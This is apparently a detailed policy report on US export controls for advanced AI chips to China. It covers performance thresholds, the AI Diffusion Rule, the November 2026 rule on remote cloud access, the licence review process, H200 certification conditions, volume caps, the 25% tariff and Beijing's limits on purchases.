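BIS has also controlled whole systems since 2022. Items for a Chinese supercomputer need a licence if the machine can perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. It would take about 100,000 H20s to reach the 64-bit threshold, at about one trillion operations a second each, but only about 4,500 to reach the 32-bit one. A seller could therefore have needed a licence for the H20 even before the 2025 letter, if it knew the chips were going into a cluster that large and compact. Sellers often don't know this, and Kendler advised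 those who had public information about a machine's speed but not its floor space to ask BIS.

The November 2026 rule on remote access also sets its limit for the whole system, at 12 million aggregate TPP (about 760 H100s), regardless of the size of the room.

Controls on individual chips also have to cover larger products that contain them. One company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to exempt civilian products that contained just one controlled chip. BIS refused, because exporters could then avoid the control by putting chips into computers before shipping them.

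### Gaming cards and scientific machines

Graphics cards for games do the same kind of arithmetic as accelerators, so the 2023 rule exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Faster gaming chips could go to China after a 25-day notification. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,300. Within weeks of the rule taking effect, Nvidia had a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

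The exemption depends partly on how the maker describes its product, and nothing in a gaming chip prevents a buyer from putting it in a data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepted this risk because the alternative was to license a mass-market product. It already had some experience of that with Iran, Syria and North Korea. In 2022 it set a much lower limit for those countries, 8 trillion operations a second, which many phones exceed. A year later it extended an existing exception for consumer devices to cover these chips.

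Scientific chips are harder to exclude from the controls with a speed limit. Simulations of the climate or of molecules often need 64-bit numbers, and a chip's TPP score rises in proportion to the length of the numbers it handles. AMD's MI250X, which powers several scientific supercomputers, does about 96 trillion 64-bit operations a second, for a score of about 6,100. That would put it over the limit even if it could do no AI arithmetic. BIS instead excludes some scientific equipment by type. A DNA sequencer, for instance, does not count as a general-purpose computer, so it stays outside the computer entry even if it contains a fast chip.

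### What it costs to use weaker chips

Enough weak chips can do as much arithmetic as a few strong ones, so what matters in practice is how much the substitution costs. The training run described at the start of this report needed 30,000 H100s for four months. The table shows how many of each other chip would provide the same total TPP. It uses assumed prices of $25,000 for an H100, $12,000 for an H20 and $1,800 for an RTX 4090 D, and excludes the cost of servers, networks and buildings.

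| Chip | Number needed | Cost of chips | Power for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 30,000 | $750 million | 21 MW |
| H20 | 200,600 | $2.4 billion | 80 MW |
| RTX 4090 D | 100,900 | $180 million | 43 MW |

H800s would replace H100s one for one, with a slower link, so the 2022 threshold imposed hardly any penalty. Using H20s instead would make the total cost of the chips about three times as high. Nearly all of the added cost is hardware, because the extra electricity for four months would cost only about $14 million at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The H20 cluster would also need nearly seven times as many chips, so something would break nearly seven times as often.

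A rich company or a government could pay this. The 1.5 million H20s that Epoch AI thinks Nvidia sold in China would have been enough for seven such clusters if one buyer had owned them all. But a control can be useful without making training impossible. If a developer is limited by money, a cost 3.2 times as high cuts its computing power by a factor of 3.2. With computing power growing fivefold a year, the formula in the previous section gives a lag of about nine months.

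The gaming cards cost a quarter as much as the H100s but would sit idle most of the time, because each has only 24 gigabytes of memory and exchanges data at about 64 gigabytes a second, a fourteenth of the H100's rate. The main limits on these chips are memory and link speed, which TPP does not measure.

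## Deciding which countries, buyers and remote users need a licence

BIS has to set limits for the chips and decide which sales of them need a licence. It can base that decision on the country the chips are going to, where the buyer has its headquarters, or who will use the computing power. American rules now use all three tests, and a sale that meets any one of them needs a licence unless an exemption applies.

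The destination test is the easiest for a seller to apply, because the seller knows where it is sending the goods. In 2022 the test covered mainly China and Macau. BIS extended it in October 2023 to Vietnam, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and other countries, after seeing Chinese organisations get restricted goods through third countries, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). But a Chinese company could still set up a subsidiary in a country not on the list.

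The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore added the headquarters test in the same month. It covers companies from restricted countries and their subsidiaries, wherever they operate. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries besides Macau, but China matters far more than the rest because its companies want so many chips. The test depends on corporate records, which a company can change. For example, a start-up founded in Shanghai that moves its head office and holding company to Singapore may no longer count as Chinese, even if most of its engineers stay in Shanghai.

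The user test dates only from November 2026. It addresses the government's concern most directly, since a model trained in Malaysia works just as well in Beijing. It is also the hardest to apply, because a chip seller has to find out about the data centre's customers, who may change long after delivery.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a few days before President Biden left office, BIS extended the destination test to the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Rule put countries into three groups:

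| Countries | What buyers there could get |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Chips with hardly any limit |
| More than 100 others, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore | A national allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025–2027, with exemptions |
| China, Macau and the embargoed countries | Almost nothing, as before |

The national allowance equalled about 49,900 H100s or 14,600 B300s. One large data centre could have used it up, so the exemptions were important. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence, and those chips did not count against the allowance.

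Approved data-centre companies were also exempt. An American or allied company could get approval to build in most of the world if it met security standards, kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and the 18 allies, and put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company from one of the middle countries could apply for a different approval, which allowed it computing power equal to about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027.

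The rule also controlled a trained model's weights (its parameters) if the developer kept them secret and had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model. The trillion-parameter model described earlier would have been just over that threshold.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) explains that BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving cooperative buyers the large clusters they needed. Under a worldwide licence requirement, smugglers could not simply move their orders to a country without controls. The allowances would also have kept most of the largest training systems in the United States and allied countries, and governments that wanted more chips would have had to negotiate with Washington.

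Many of those governments were friendly, and they resented the ranking. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, and the European Commission objected publicly. Chip companies complained about the paperwork and warned that customers who expected to reach a limit would turn to Chinese suppliers. This was unlikely in 2025, because Huawei could not make enough chips even for China. It was more plausible in the longer term, since a government planning data centres for 2030 would want a supplier that could not suddenly cut it off.

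Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that doing so would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

### What remained in force

BIS left the text of the unenforced rule in the regulations for another 18 months. That text had replaced the older list of licensed countries with a worldwide requirement, so the regulations, read literally, required a licence to export an H100 to France. Anyone who ignored the rule had to guess how much of the older system had come back. Some parts of the rule only restated earlier BIS guidance, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not tell whether those parts were still valid.

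In mid-2026 BIS issued guidance on the headquarters test, clarifying that certain controls from before the AI Diffusion Rule were still in effect, according to the National Law Review (2026). This made it hard to argue that the headquarters test had lapsed. The November 2026 rule then removed the country groups, the small-order exemption, the approvals for data-centre companies and the control on model weights. It kept an exception that helps companies move chips between countries during manufacturing.

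### Why renting largely escaped control

Renting computing capacity over a network moves no hardware, and in 2009 BIS advised that a company selling it was providing a service rather than exporting the computer. Apparently, nobody broke the law if a Chinese developer rented a cluster in a country where chips needed no licence and the cluster's owner was not a company from a restricted country.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that as the controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the ten largest importers of AI chips, ranking well above what the size of their economies would suggest. Some of the chips probably went on to China illegally, but a company that could rent chips lawfully had less reason to smuggle them. According to Mondaq's *Post-Recission* (2025), one Chinese company reportedly sent engineers to Malaysia with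 80 terabytes of training data to build models in data centres there and take the models home.

BIS had some power over rentals. When it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, it warned that cloud providers might need a licence if they knew a customer was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Few Chinese customers would disclose either purpose. The January 2026 rule on H200s also required Chinese buyers to screen their own customers for unauthorised remote access, but only for chips sold to China under that rule.

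The Institute for Progress estimates that China may be renting roughly 1.1 million H100e by the end of 2026, nearly a quarter of its total. Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority over these rentals. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill would let BIS control remote access under the 2018 export act, as it can already control exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It is not one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed in December to attach to the defence bill.

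### The control on data centres

The administration did not wait for the bill. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with that term in government documents.

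The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips or servers if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for a restricted-country company. The data centre can be in any foreign country. BIS reviews applications case by case and can refuse them, but the rule does not ban these rentals.

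Legally, the rule still controls hardware. It covers rentals that begin after delivery because the EAR define a transfer within a foreign country to include a change in an item's use or user. If an operator buys H200s for local banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer, that change counts as a transfer, and the operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers must warn their customers about this requirement when they ship without a licence.

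The requirement also applies when the chips are built into a foreign server. The EAR normally do not cover a foreign product with only a small share of American content, but a re-exporter that knows about the prohibited use cannot rely on that exception.

The section doesn't appear to cover Chinese companies that rent chips located in the United States, because those chips are never exported. The Remote Access Security Act could cover those rentals, because it would let BIS control remote access.

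### A Malaysian data centre

An H200 has a TPP of 15,832. If a Malaysian data centre rents 757 of them to a Chinese-owned company, it provides

757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824 TPP

which is just below the limit. One more chip brings the total to 12,000,656, so the licence requirement starts at the 758th chip. H200s usually come in servers of eight, and the 95th server would take the total over the line. With B300s, the licence requirement would start at the 223rd chip.

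The table compares this rental with some variations, assuming that the operator already has the chips. The older control in the last column is BIS's headquarters test as the bureau now interprets it.

| Rental | Aggregate TPP | Licence under section 744.24? | Licence under the older control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 757 of 10,000 H200s, to a Chinese-owned company | 11,984,824 | No | No |
| 758 of 10,000 H200s, to the same company | 12,000,656 | Yes | No |
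| 400 H200s at each of two linked sites with 5,000 each | 12,665,600 | Yes | No |
| 400 H200s at each of two separate sites with 5,000 each | 6,332,800 at each | No | No |
| 800 of 10,000 H200s, to a Singaporean company training a model for a Chinese one | 12,665,600 | Yes | Probably not |
| 60 of 100 H200s, to a Chinese-owned company | 949,920 | No | Yes |

Sites are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a single whole. Digital links count, so the sites need no special cable. This definition suits training, because chips working on one model have to exchange results constantly, and an operator that connects two sites well enough for that has probably linked them. It is less suited to inference, which means running finished models for users. A company could rent 757 H200s from each of ten unrelated operators and send each request to whichever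 site had spare capacity. It is unclear whether the company's own software would then make the sites "linked".

It is also unclear whether the 12 million limit applies to each restricted-country company or to all of them together. BIS refers to "companies" in the rule's summary and "an entity" in its explanation, and the law firms' summaries differ in the same way. If two unrelated Chinese tenants rent 400 chips each from one data centre, the operator needs a licence only if the limit applies to their combined use. Katten advises operators to track the computing power they provide to each customer group, but a cautious operator would also track the total.

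The Singaporean tenant matters because of the words "to or for". According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS explains that a rental is "for" a restricted-country company if the tenant trains models for that company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. Read literally, the last condition would cover a French developer that trains on 5,000 rented chips and sells chatbot subscriptions to a Chinese carmaker. BIS may not intend this, but a supplier that assumes so and is wrong has broken the law.

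### The older control and past rentals

The 12 million limit makes no difference to the small data centre in the last row of the table. Since 2023, the headquarters test has covered chips supplied "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. BIS now says that this always included cases where such a company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or was the data centre's exclusive or primary remote user. Primary means using more than half of the total computing power, so the operator of 100 chips needs a licence once a Chinese tenant uses 51 of them.

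Which control applies also affects the chance of approval. H200s may get case-by-case review under either one, but B300s face a presumption of denial under the headquarters test and not under section 744.24. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of renting 1,000 B300s in a data centre with 10,000 than of renting 60 in one with 100. This seems backwards if the aim is to prevent large training runs, though it makes more sense as a way to stop Chinese companies from setting up data centres abroad under other owners' names.

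BIS has told companies that broke this older requirement to disclose their violations voluntarily. The National Law Review article calls the interpretation retroactive, and Morrison Foerster considers it contestable. The wording gives BIS an argument, because "for" is broader than "to". If a Malaysian company builds a data centre solely for a Chinese tenant, it is natural to say the company bought the chips for that tenant.

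The history supports the critics. In the same 2023 rule, BIS asked the public how it should deal with cloud computing, which suggests it did not believe the rule already controlled the most important cases. It then watched rentals grow for three years without publishing the 50% test. BIS can probably enforce its interpretation from now on, but a company facing a penalty for a lease it signed in 2024 would have a good argument that it had no fair warning.

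### Existing rentals and recommender systems

Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted-country companies must get a licence within 90 days of 19 November 2026, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", which suggests BIS would cut off their supply of new chips. A data centre that depends on regular upgrades would take this seriously, but one that plans to close in two years might not.

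The operator must have received the licence by then, not just applied for it. The Legal 500 points out that BIS has not explained what happens to an operator still waiting on day 91. BIS also did not define "significant volume" for this purpose, though A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reasonably expects it to mean more than 12 million TPP.

Commercial recommender systems, which rank products in an online shop or choose the next video on a social media service, are exempt. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. To qualify, a system must only rank, filter or suggest things to users, and must not generate text, images, audio, video or software. The supplier must also send BIS details of the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it has made.

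Without this exemption, the rule would have disrupted Chinese shopping and video services with many users outside China, possibly for little gain in security. But a tenant could switch the chips from running a recommender system to training a language model without moving them. The exemption therefore relies heavily on what tenants report about their own work and on whatever audits of rented capacity the supplier can arrange.

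The preamble also conflicts with the rule on operators serving recommender systems. Under the preamble, they can continue for 90 days and then need a licence, but the rule exempts them. The rule would normally prevail, but Katten recommends that companies confirm the exemption is available before relying on it.

### The five new countries

The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destination test, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The test now covers about 45 countries, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Malaysian operator in the example now needs a licence to import even one H200, whoever its tenants are.

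Buyers headquartered in the United States, and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, do not need this licence. Their suppliers must report each month's shipments to BIS the following month, listing the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, the end users, the products, their TPP, the quantities and the dates. The exemption applies only to the destination test, so an American cloud company in Malaysia that rents 758 H200s to a Chinese tenant still needs a licence under section 744.24.

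The strictness of the review varies with the destination:

| Destination | Licence needed? | BIS's usual approach |
|---|---|---|
| Most allies, such as Germany and Japan | Only for restricted buyers or uses | – |
| Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and most others on the older list | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless BIS has approved every recipient | Presumption of approval |
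| The five new countries | Yes, except for US-headquartered buyers | Case by case |
| China and Macau | Yes | Case by case for the H200 and similar chips, otherwise presumption of denial |
| Other embargoed countries | Yes | Presumption of denial |

A Malaysian company therefore starts from a weaker position than a Vietnamese or Saudi one, although Malaysia was not on the list until November. BIS will consider how well each of the five countries enforces its own export controls and how much it cooperates with American investigators, so these countries can presumably improve their chances.

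Malaysia had already tried to avoid this treatment. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export advanced American chips or move them through the country, and its trade ministry promised strict legal action against offenders, as The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* reports. But the permits only cover chips that leave Malaysia, so they don't stop a Chinese tenant from using chips in a Malaysian data centre. In November 2026 the trade minister said that data centres would also have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Neither disclosure would identify tenants, though heavy power use at a site with few declared customers might prompt questions.

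The host countries' main grievance is likely to be commercial. A Malaysian cloud company has to wait for a US licensing decision, while an American competitor next door can buy the same servers if it files a monthly report. This makes some sense as security policy, because BIS can investigate and punish American companies more easily, but it also gives those companies a large advantage in a growing market. That advantage may not last, because the president has talked about restricting American companies' data centres abroad as well, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

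Washington has threatened import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A country such as Malaysia could therefore face pressure from both governments over the same tenant.

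### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has been on the licensed list since October 2023, and American officials have long worried about the country's ties to China. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put it in the middle group. In May 2025, just after the United States dropped that rule, the two governments announced a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of power. Each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the campus could power about 3.5 million of them, or 70 times the rule's national allowance.

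In July 2026 BIS changed its country groups in the Emirates' favour, and the November rule kept that treatment. Most shipments there still need a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve them. A shipment needs no licence if the recipient and every end user are on BIS's list of approved companies.

Like the Diffusion Rule's approvals, this arrangement relies on trust in particular companies, but it is available to only one country. Its advocates can point out that Emirati companies want American chips badly enough to accept conditions, and a campus built with those chips is unlikely to switch to Huawei. The risk is that so much computing power in one place would be valuable to Chinese tenants. Section 744.24 still applies, so an approved Emirati company would need a licence before renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese developer. Because shipments to approved companies are not reviewed,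 the supplier's knowledge of later tenants matters more.

### Is 12 million the right limit?

At 40% of the H200's peak speed, it would take 757 of them about 13 years to train the trillion-parameter model described earlier. The limit therefore prevents a Chinese company from training a leading model on a single unlicensed rental. Smaller models are another matter. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s to train its V3 model, and an H200 has the same arithmetic speed and a faster link. The training would take 757 H200s about five months:

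2,788,000 hours ÷ 757 = 3,683 hours, or 153 days

That leaves out the experiments that DeepSeek ran beforehand. Still, someone who wants to stop Chinese companies from training capable models abroad could reasonably find the limit too high. It will also allow more in practice as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed by a factor of three each year, then a year later a tenant could train an equally good model in 51 days. Better chips do not have this effect, because the limit applies to total arithmetic, so a tenant with faster chips is allowed fewer of them.

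Cloud companies have the opposite complaint, that the limit is too low. At an assumed $2.50 an hour per chip, the largest rental of H200s allowed without a licence is worth about $16.6 million a year, a small contract for a big provider. Many Chinese customers above that size presumably want to run customer service software or design cars, and they could take their business to a Chinese cloud company. The limit is also only about 2.5% of the 30,000 chips in the earlier training example, and it will be a smaller share of leading training systems as they grow.

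Much of the compliance work falls on providers with few or no Chinese customers. To show that they are below the limit, they need to know who their customers' customers are and what those customers do with the computing power. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle them to this information. Even with a higher limit, a large provider would have to ask the same questions to find out whether it had reached it. Clarifying the meaning of "for" would help more than raising the limit, since it would tell providers how far down the chain of customers they have to look.

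A much lower limit would require BIS to review many more small rentals. Even at the present limit, 1.1 million rented H100e would fill about 1,450 rentals of 758 chips each, though the real number of applications should be far smaller because Chinese companies tend to rent in large clusters. The limit BIS chose lets officials concentrate on those clusters. Its main weakness is that a tenant can spread its work over several unrelated providers. The providers may not know about each other, so BIS would have to combine information from all of them to notice.

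## Judging a licence application and setting its conditions

Exporters apply to BIS for a licence online. The application names the seller, the buyer, any middlemen and the final user, and gives the product's control-list code, quantity, value and intended use. For most licensed goods worth more than $50,000, a buyer in China must normally also supply an end-user statement from China's commerce ministry.

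An executive order of 1995 lets the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application alongside Commerce, and sets a deadline for each step:

| Step | Who decides | Days to decide | Days to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS | 9 | – |
| Recommendations | State, Defense and Energy | 30 | – |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, a Commerce official | 14 | 5 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 11 | 5 |
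| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority vote | 11 | 5 |

The steps add up to 90 days, after which an unresolved case goes to the president. Most applications never get past the second step, because the departments agree. A department that misses its 30 days counts as having no objection.

The Operating Committee gives Commerce an advantage. Its chair hears the other departments but doesn't have to follow the majority, so a department that loses has to persuade one of its own senior officials to appeal within five days. Few officials will appeal over an ordinary sale. An appeal is also of little use once the president has announced that he wants the sales to go ahead, as he did with the H200 in December 2025.

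An application can take much longer than 90 days, because the count pauses while BIS waits for more information from the applicant, checks a buyer abroad or seeks assurances from a foreign government. In fiscal 2023 BIS handled 37,943 applications of all kinds, took 38 days on average and denied about 2%. By August 2025 thousands of applications were stuck, and an official told Reuters that the backlog was the longest in more than 30 years. Exporters can lose orders through such delays as well as through refusals.

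### What the review policy changes

Applications go through the same steps whether BIS starts from a presumption of denial or reviews them case by case, but the choice affects who has to make the argument. A department that objects only has to point to the policy under a presumption of denial, while under case-by-case review it needs a reason specific to the buyer or shipment.

The low denial rate is weak evidence about either policy, since companies seldom apply when they expect a denial. When the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the H200 to case-by-case review, it expected the change alone to bring about 100 more applications a year.

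BIS can still approve licences under a presumption of denial. In 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records showing that BIS had approved 113 licences, worth $61 billion, for suppliers of Huawei in about five months. Huawei was on the Entity List at the time, under a policy that combined a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for less advanced goods. A licence sets only the maximum that a company may ship, and the company may ship much less.

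### Nine certifications for an H200

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the January 2026 change by saying that H200 sales "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The conditions are nine certifications. An exporter that neither provides them nor commits to providing them before shipment still faces a presumption of denial.

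Several licence conditions concern supply. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also certify that the exports will not divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users. The first condition covers Blackwell orders as well as H200 orders, and should be hard to certify when chips are scarce. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2026 that the company had a backlog of demand for its newest chips. The allowance for "normal lead times" gives exporters some leeway, because the normal wait for a scarce chip can be long.

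The laboratory that tests the chips must have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there and have no stake in the sale beyond its fee. It picks its own sample from each shipment and confirms the chip's speed, memory and links to other chips. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory. BIS's press release says the tests will verify security as well as performance, but the rule covers only technical capabilities and functions.

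The remaining conditions concern the buyer. The exporter has to:

- confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no Entity List company is a party to the sale or will get remote access
- describe the buyer's physical security and the checks it makes on its own customers
- list any intended cloud customers located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela
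- verify, if the buyer rents out computing power, that model weights trained on the chips will not go to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees.

Alibaba rents out computing power and also publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition on weights would stop it from publishing a model that it had trained on licensed H200s. An American exporter has no obvious way to find out which chips Alibaba used for which model, so it would have to rely on Alibaba's word.

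The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it will routinely confirm buyers' certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but none of the nine certifications requires a buyer to admit inspectors. BIS estimated that the rule would add 100 applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or 17 minutes per application. An exporter would need far longer to assemble the supporting data properly.

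### The volume cap

One of the nine certifications limits how much an exporter can send to China and Macau. The chips' total computing power may be no more than half of what American customers received for use in the United States between the product's first shipment there and the date of the application.

Suppose American customers have received a million H200s. Their aggregate TPP is

1,000,000 × 15,832 = 15.8 billion

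so exports may reach 7.9 billion, or 500,000 H200s. China would then have a third of the H200s in the two countries together.

The rule's preamble describes the cap in numbers of chips, while its text uses aggregate TPP. The two measures give the same limit for a single product but may differ if an application covers several. Suppose American customers have received a million A100s, at 4,992 TPP each, as well as a million H200s. A cap on each product would allow 500,000 of each. If the exporter could instead pool them, it could use its whole allowance of 10.4 billion TPP for about 658,000 H200s and no A100s. The text could be read to allow pooling, but the preamble could not, because it refers to "the product".

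The cap allows one H200 to be sold to China for every two sold to American buyers, counting sales since the chip went on the market in 2024. It is therefore loosest at the beginning, when an exporter could ship two years' worth of allowance at once. Later the cap hardly grows, because American buyers are moving to newer chips. The cap protects Americans' share of the total, but it does little to limit the first large shipment, which would have the most effect on relative computing power.

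### What BIS approved

Licence records are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 export act to publish those for Nvidia's and AMD's chips. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information for China* (2026). The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026, so the earliest may predate the January rule.

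BIS approved about 26% of the chips requested. This figure isn't comparable with the 2% denial rate for all goods, because it counts chips instead of applications and some requests may still have been pending. The cap alone would have prevented BIS from approving every chip requested. Selling 3.4 million chips to China would have required American deliveries of about 6.8 million similar chips, more than all the accelerators Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

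The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have links to the Chinese military. Being on that list does not by itself make a company a "military end user" under the EAR, so BIS could approve the sales without breaking its own rule. The committee also alleges that Nvidia asked to sell through companies that may be fronts for smuggling. Nvidia replied that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes".

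Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned "whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The totals don't show whether it did, because Commerce could have approved a large cloud company for ordinary commercial work after a serious review, or cut the volumes to fit the cap after a careless one. The other departments' recommendations would be better evidence, especially any objections that Commerce overruled.

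### Charging for permission

When President Trump announced the H200 decision in December 2025, he said 25% would go to the United States. The government collects this as an import tariff, although the chips are bound for China. Foundries make most of them in Taiwan, and direct shipments from there to China would still face a presumption of denial, because the January rule gives case-by-case review only to exports from the United States. The chips therefore go to the United States first, where the importer pays the tariff and the laboratory tests them.

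The government probably uses this detour because the Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exported cargo because it depended on the cargo's value and not on the services the ship had used. The 2018 export act also bars the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application. Import tariffs are easier to defend legally. In January 2026 the president imposed this tariff under a 1962 trade law that covers imports threatening national security, and exempted chips that stay in the country for American data centres.

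The earlier deal for 15% of Nvidia's H20 revenue from China had less legal protection. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it. The payment looked very much like an export tax if it was compulsory, or like a company paying for a favourable decision if it was voluntary.

Critics can say that the tariff is in effect an export tax, since it applies to chips that leave the country and exempts those that stay in American data centres. It is also odd to treat the chips as a security threat when they enter the United States but not when they go on to China. A court might well agree, but somebody would have to sue, and the obvious plaintiff is the importer, Nvidia, which would gain little by challenging the arrangement that lets it sell to China.

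The policy objection is that a government that earns money from each approval has a reason to approve more. A 25% tariff does not make a dangerous sale safe. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, the tariff on the 879,000 approved chips would raise about $5.5 billion, which is a small part of the federal budget but a large sum for an agency of BIS's size to be seen turning down. Supporters can answer that China pays more for its chips and American taxpayers get some of the profit. But the higher price also makes Huawei's chips more attractive, which weakens the administration's argument that sales keep Chinese developers using American technology.

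### China's limits on purchases

Few of the approved chips shipped at first. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that none had shipped by May 2026, and in July a US official still called exports "minimal".

Much of the delay came from Beijing. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a report by The Information that Chinese officials told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese processors first for inference. Several large internet companies later obtained about 10,000 each. Two unnamed people said that by November about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland.

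Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That figure covers the whole Hopper generation, which includes the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Even if all of it came from H200s sold at $25,000 each, that would be only 96,000 chips, less than a sixth of the reported stockpile of 600,000. Nvidia may not have counted most of the stored chips as sold, or the stockpile estimate may be too high.

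On 17 November, Kress said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's restrictions had already reduced the value of the business, which made up about 2% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter.

An American licence for a Chinese buyer therefore sets a maximum, and Beijing decides how much of it to use. Beijing can admit enough H200s to help its best developers with training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserve most of the remaining market for its own manufacturers. The policy's supporters had hoped instead that H200 sales would keep Chinese companies on American technology and take business from Huawei. Beijing had already discouraged purchases of the H20 when Washington allowed its sale in 2025,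 and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October.

Beijing can also choose when to let in the chips stockpiled in Hong Kong, and Washington would have no say in the timing. The United States treats Hong Kong as part of China for export control, so those chips already count as exported to China. BIS could still forbid their transfer to a new user, but it would be hard to get them back. If Beijing let them all in at once, they would be worth between one and four months of progress to China by the formula used earlier, depending on whether they are compared with China's total stock or its yearly supply.

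### First refusal for American customers

The executive branch can change nearly everything in the January rule without a vote. Congress has tried twice to limit that discretion.

The GAIN AI Act, from the Republican senator Jim Banks, would have required companies to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the defence bill in 2025. Supporters argued that American start-ups and universities should not have to wait while chips went to a rival. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve others, and that the bill would restrict competition to solve a problem that did not exist. Huang called the bill "detrimental" to the United States. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign with White House support, and negotiators removed the measure in December 2025, as Eastland reports. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang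 told Banks that the best chips should go to American companies, and said that he did not remember calling the bill detrimental.

The January rule adopted much of the same idea a month after the bill's defeat. Its certification about American orders protects the same customers, but only while BIS keeps the rule. The certification also depends on the exporter's own account of which customers are waiting. A customer that believed Nvidia had passed it over would have trouble proving it, because Nvidia decides what counts as a normal lead time.

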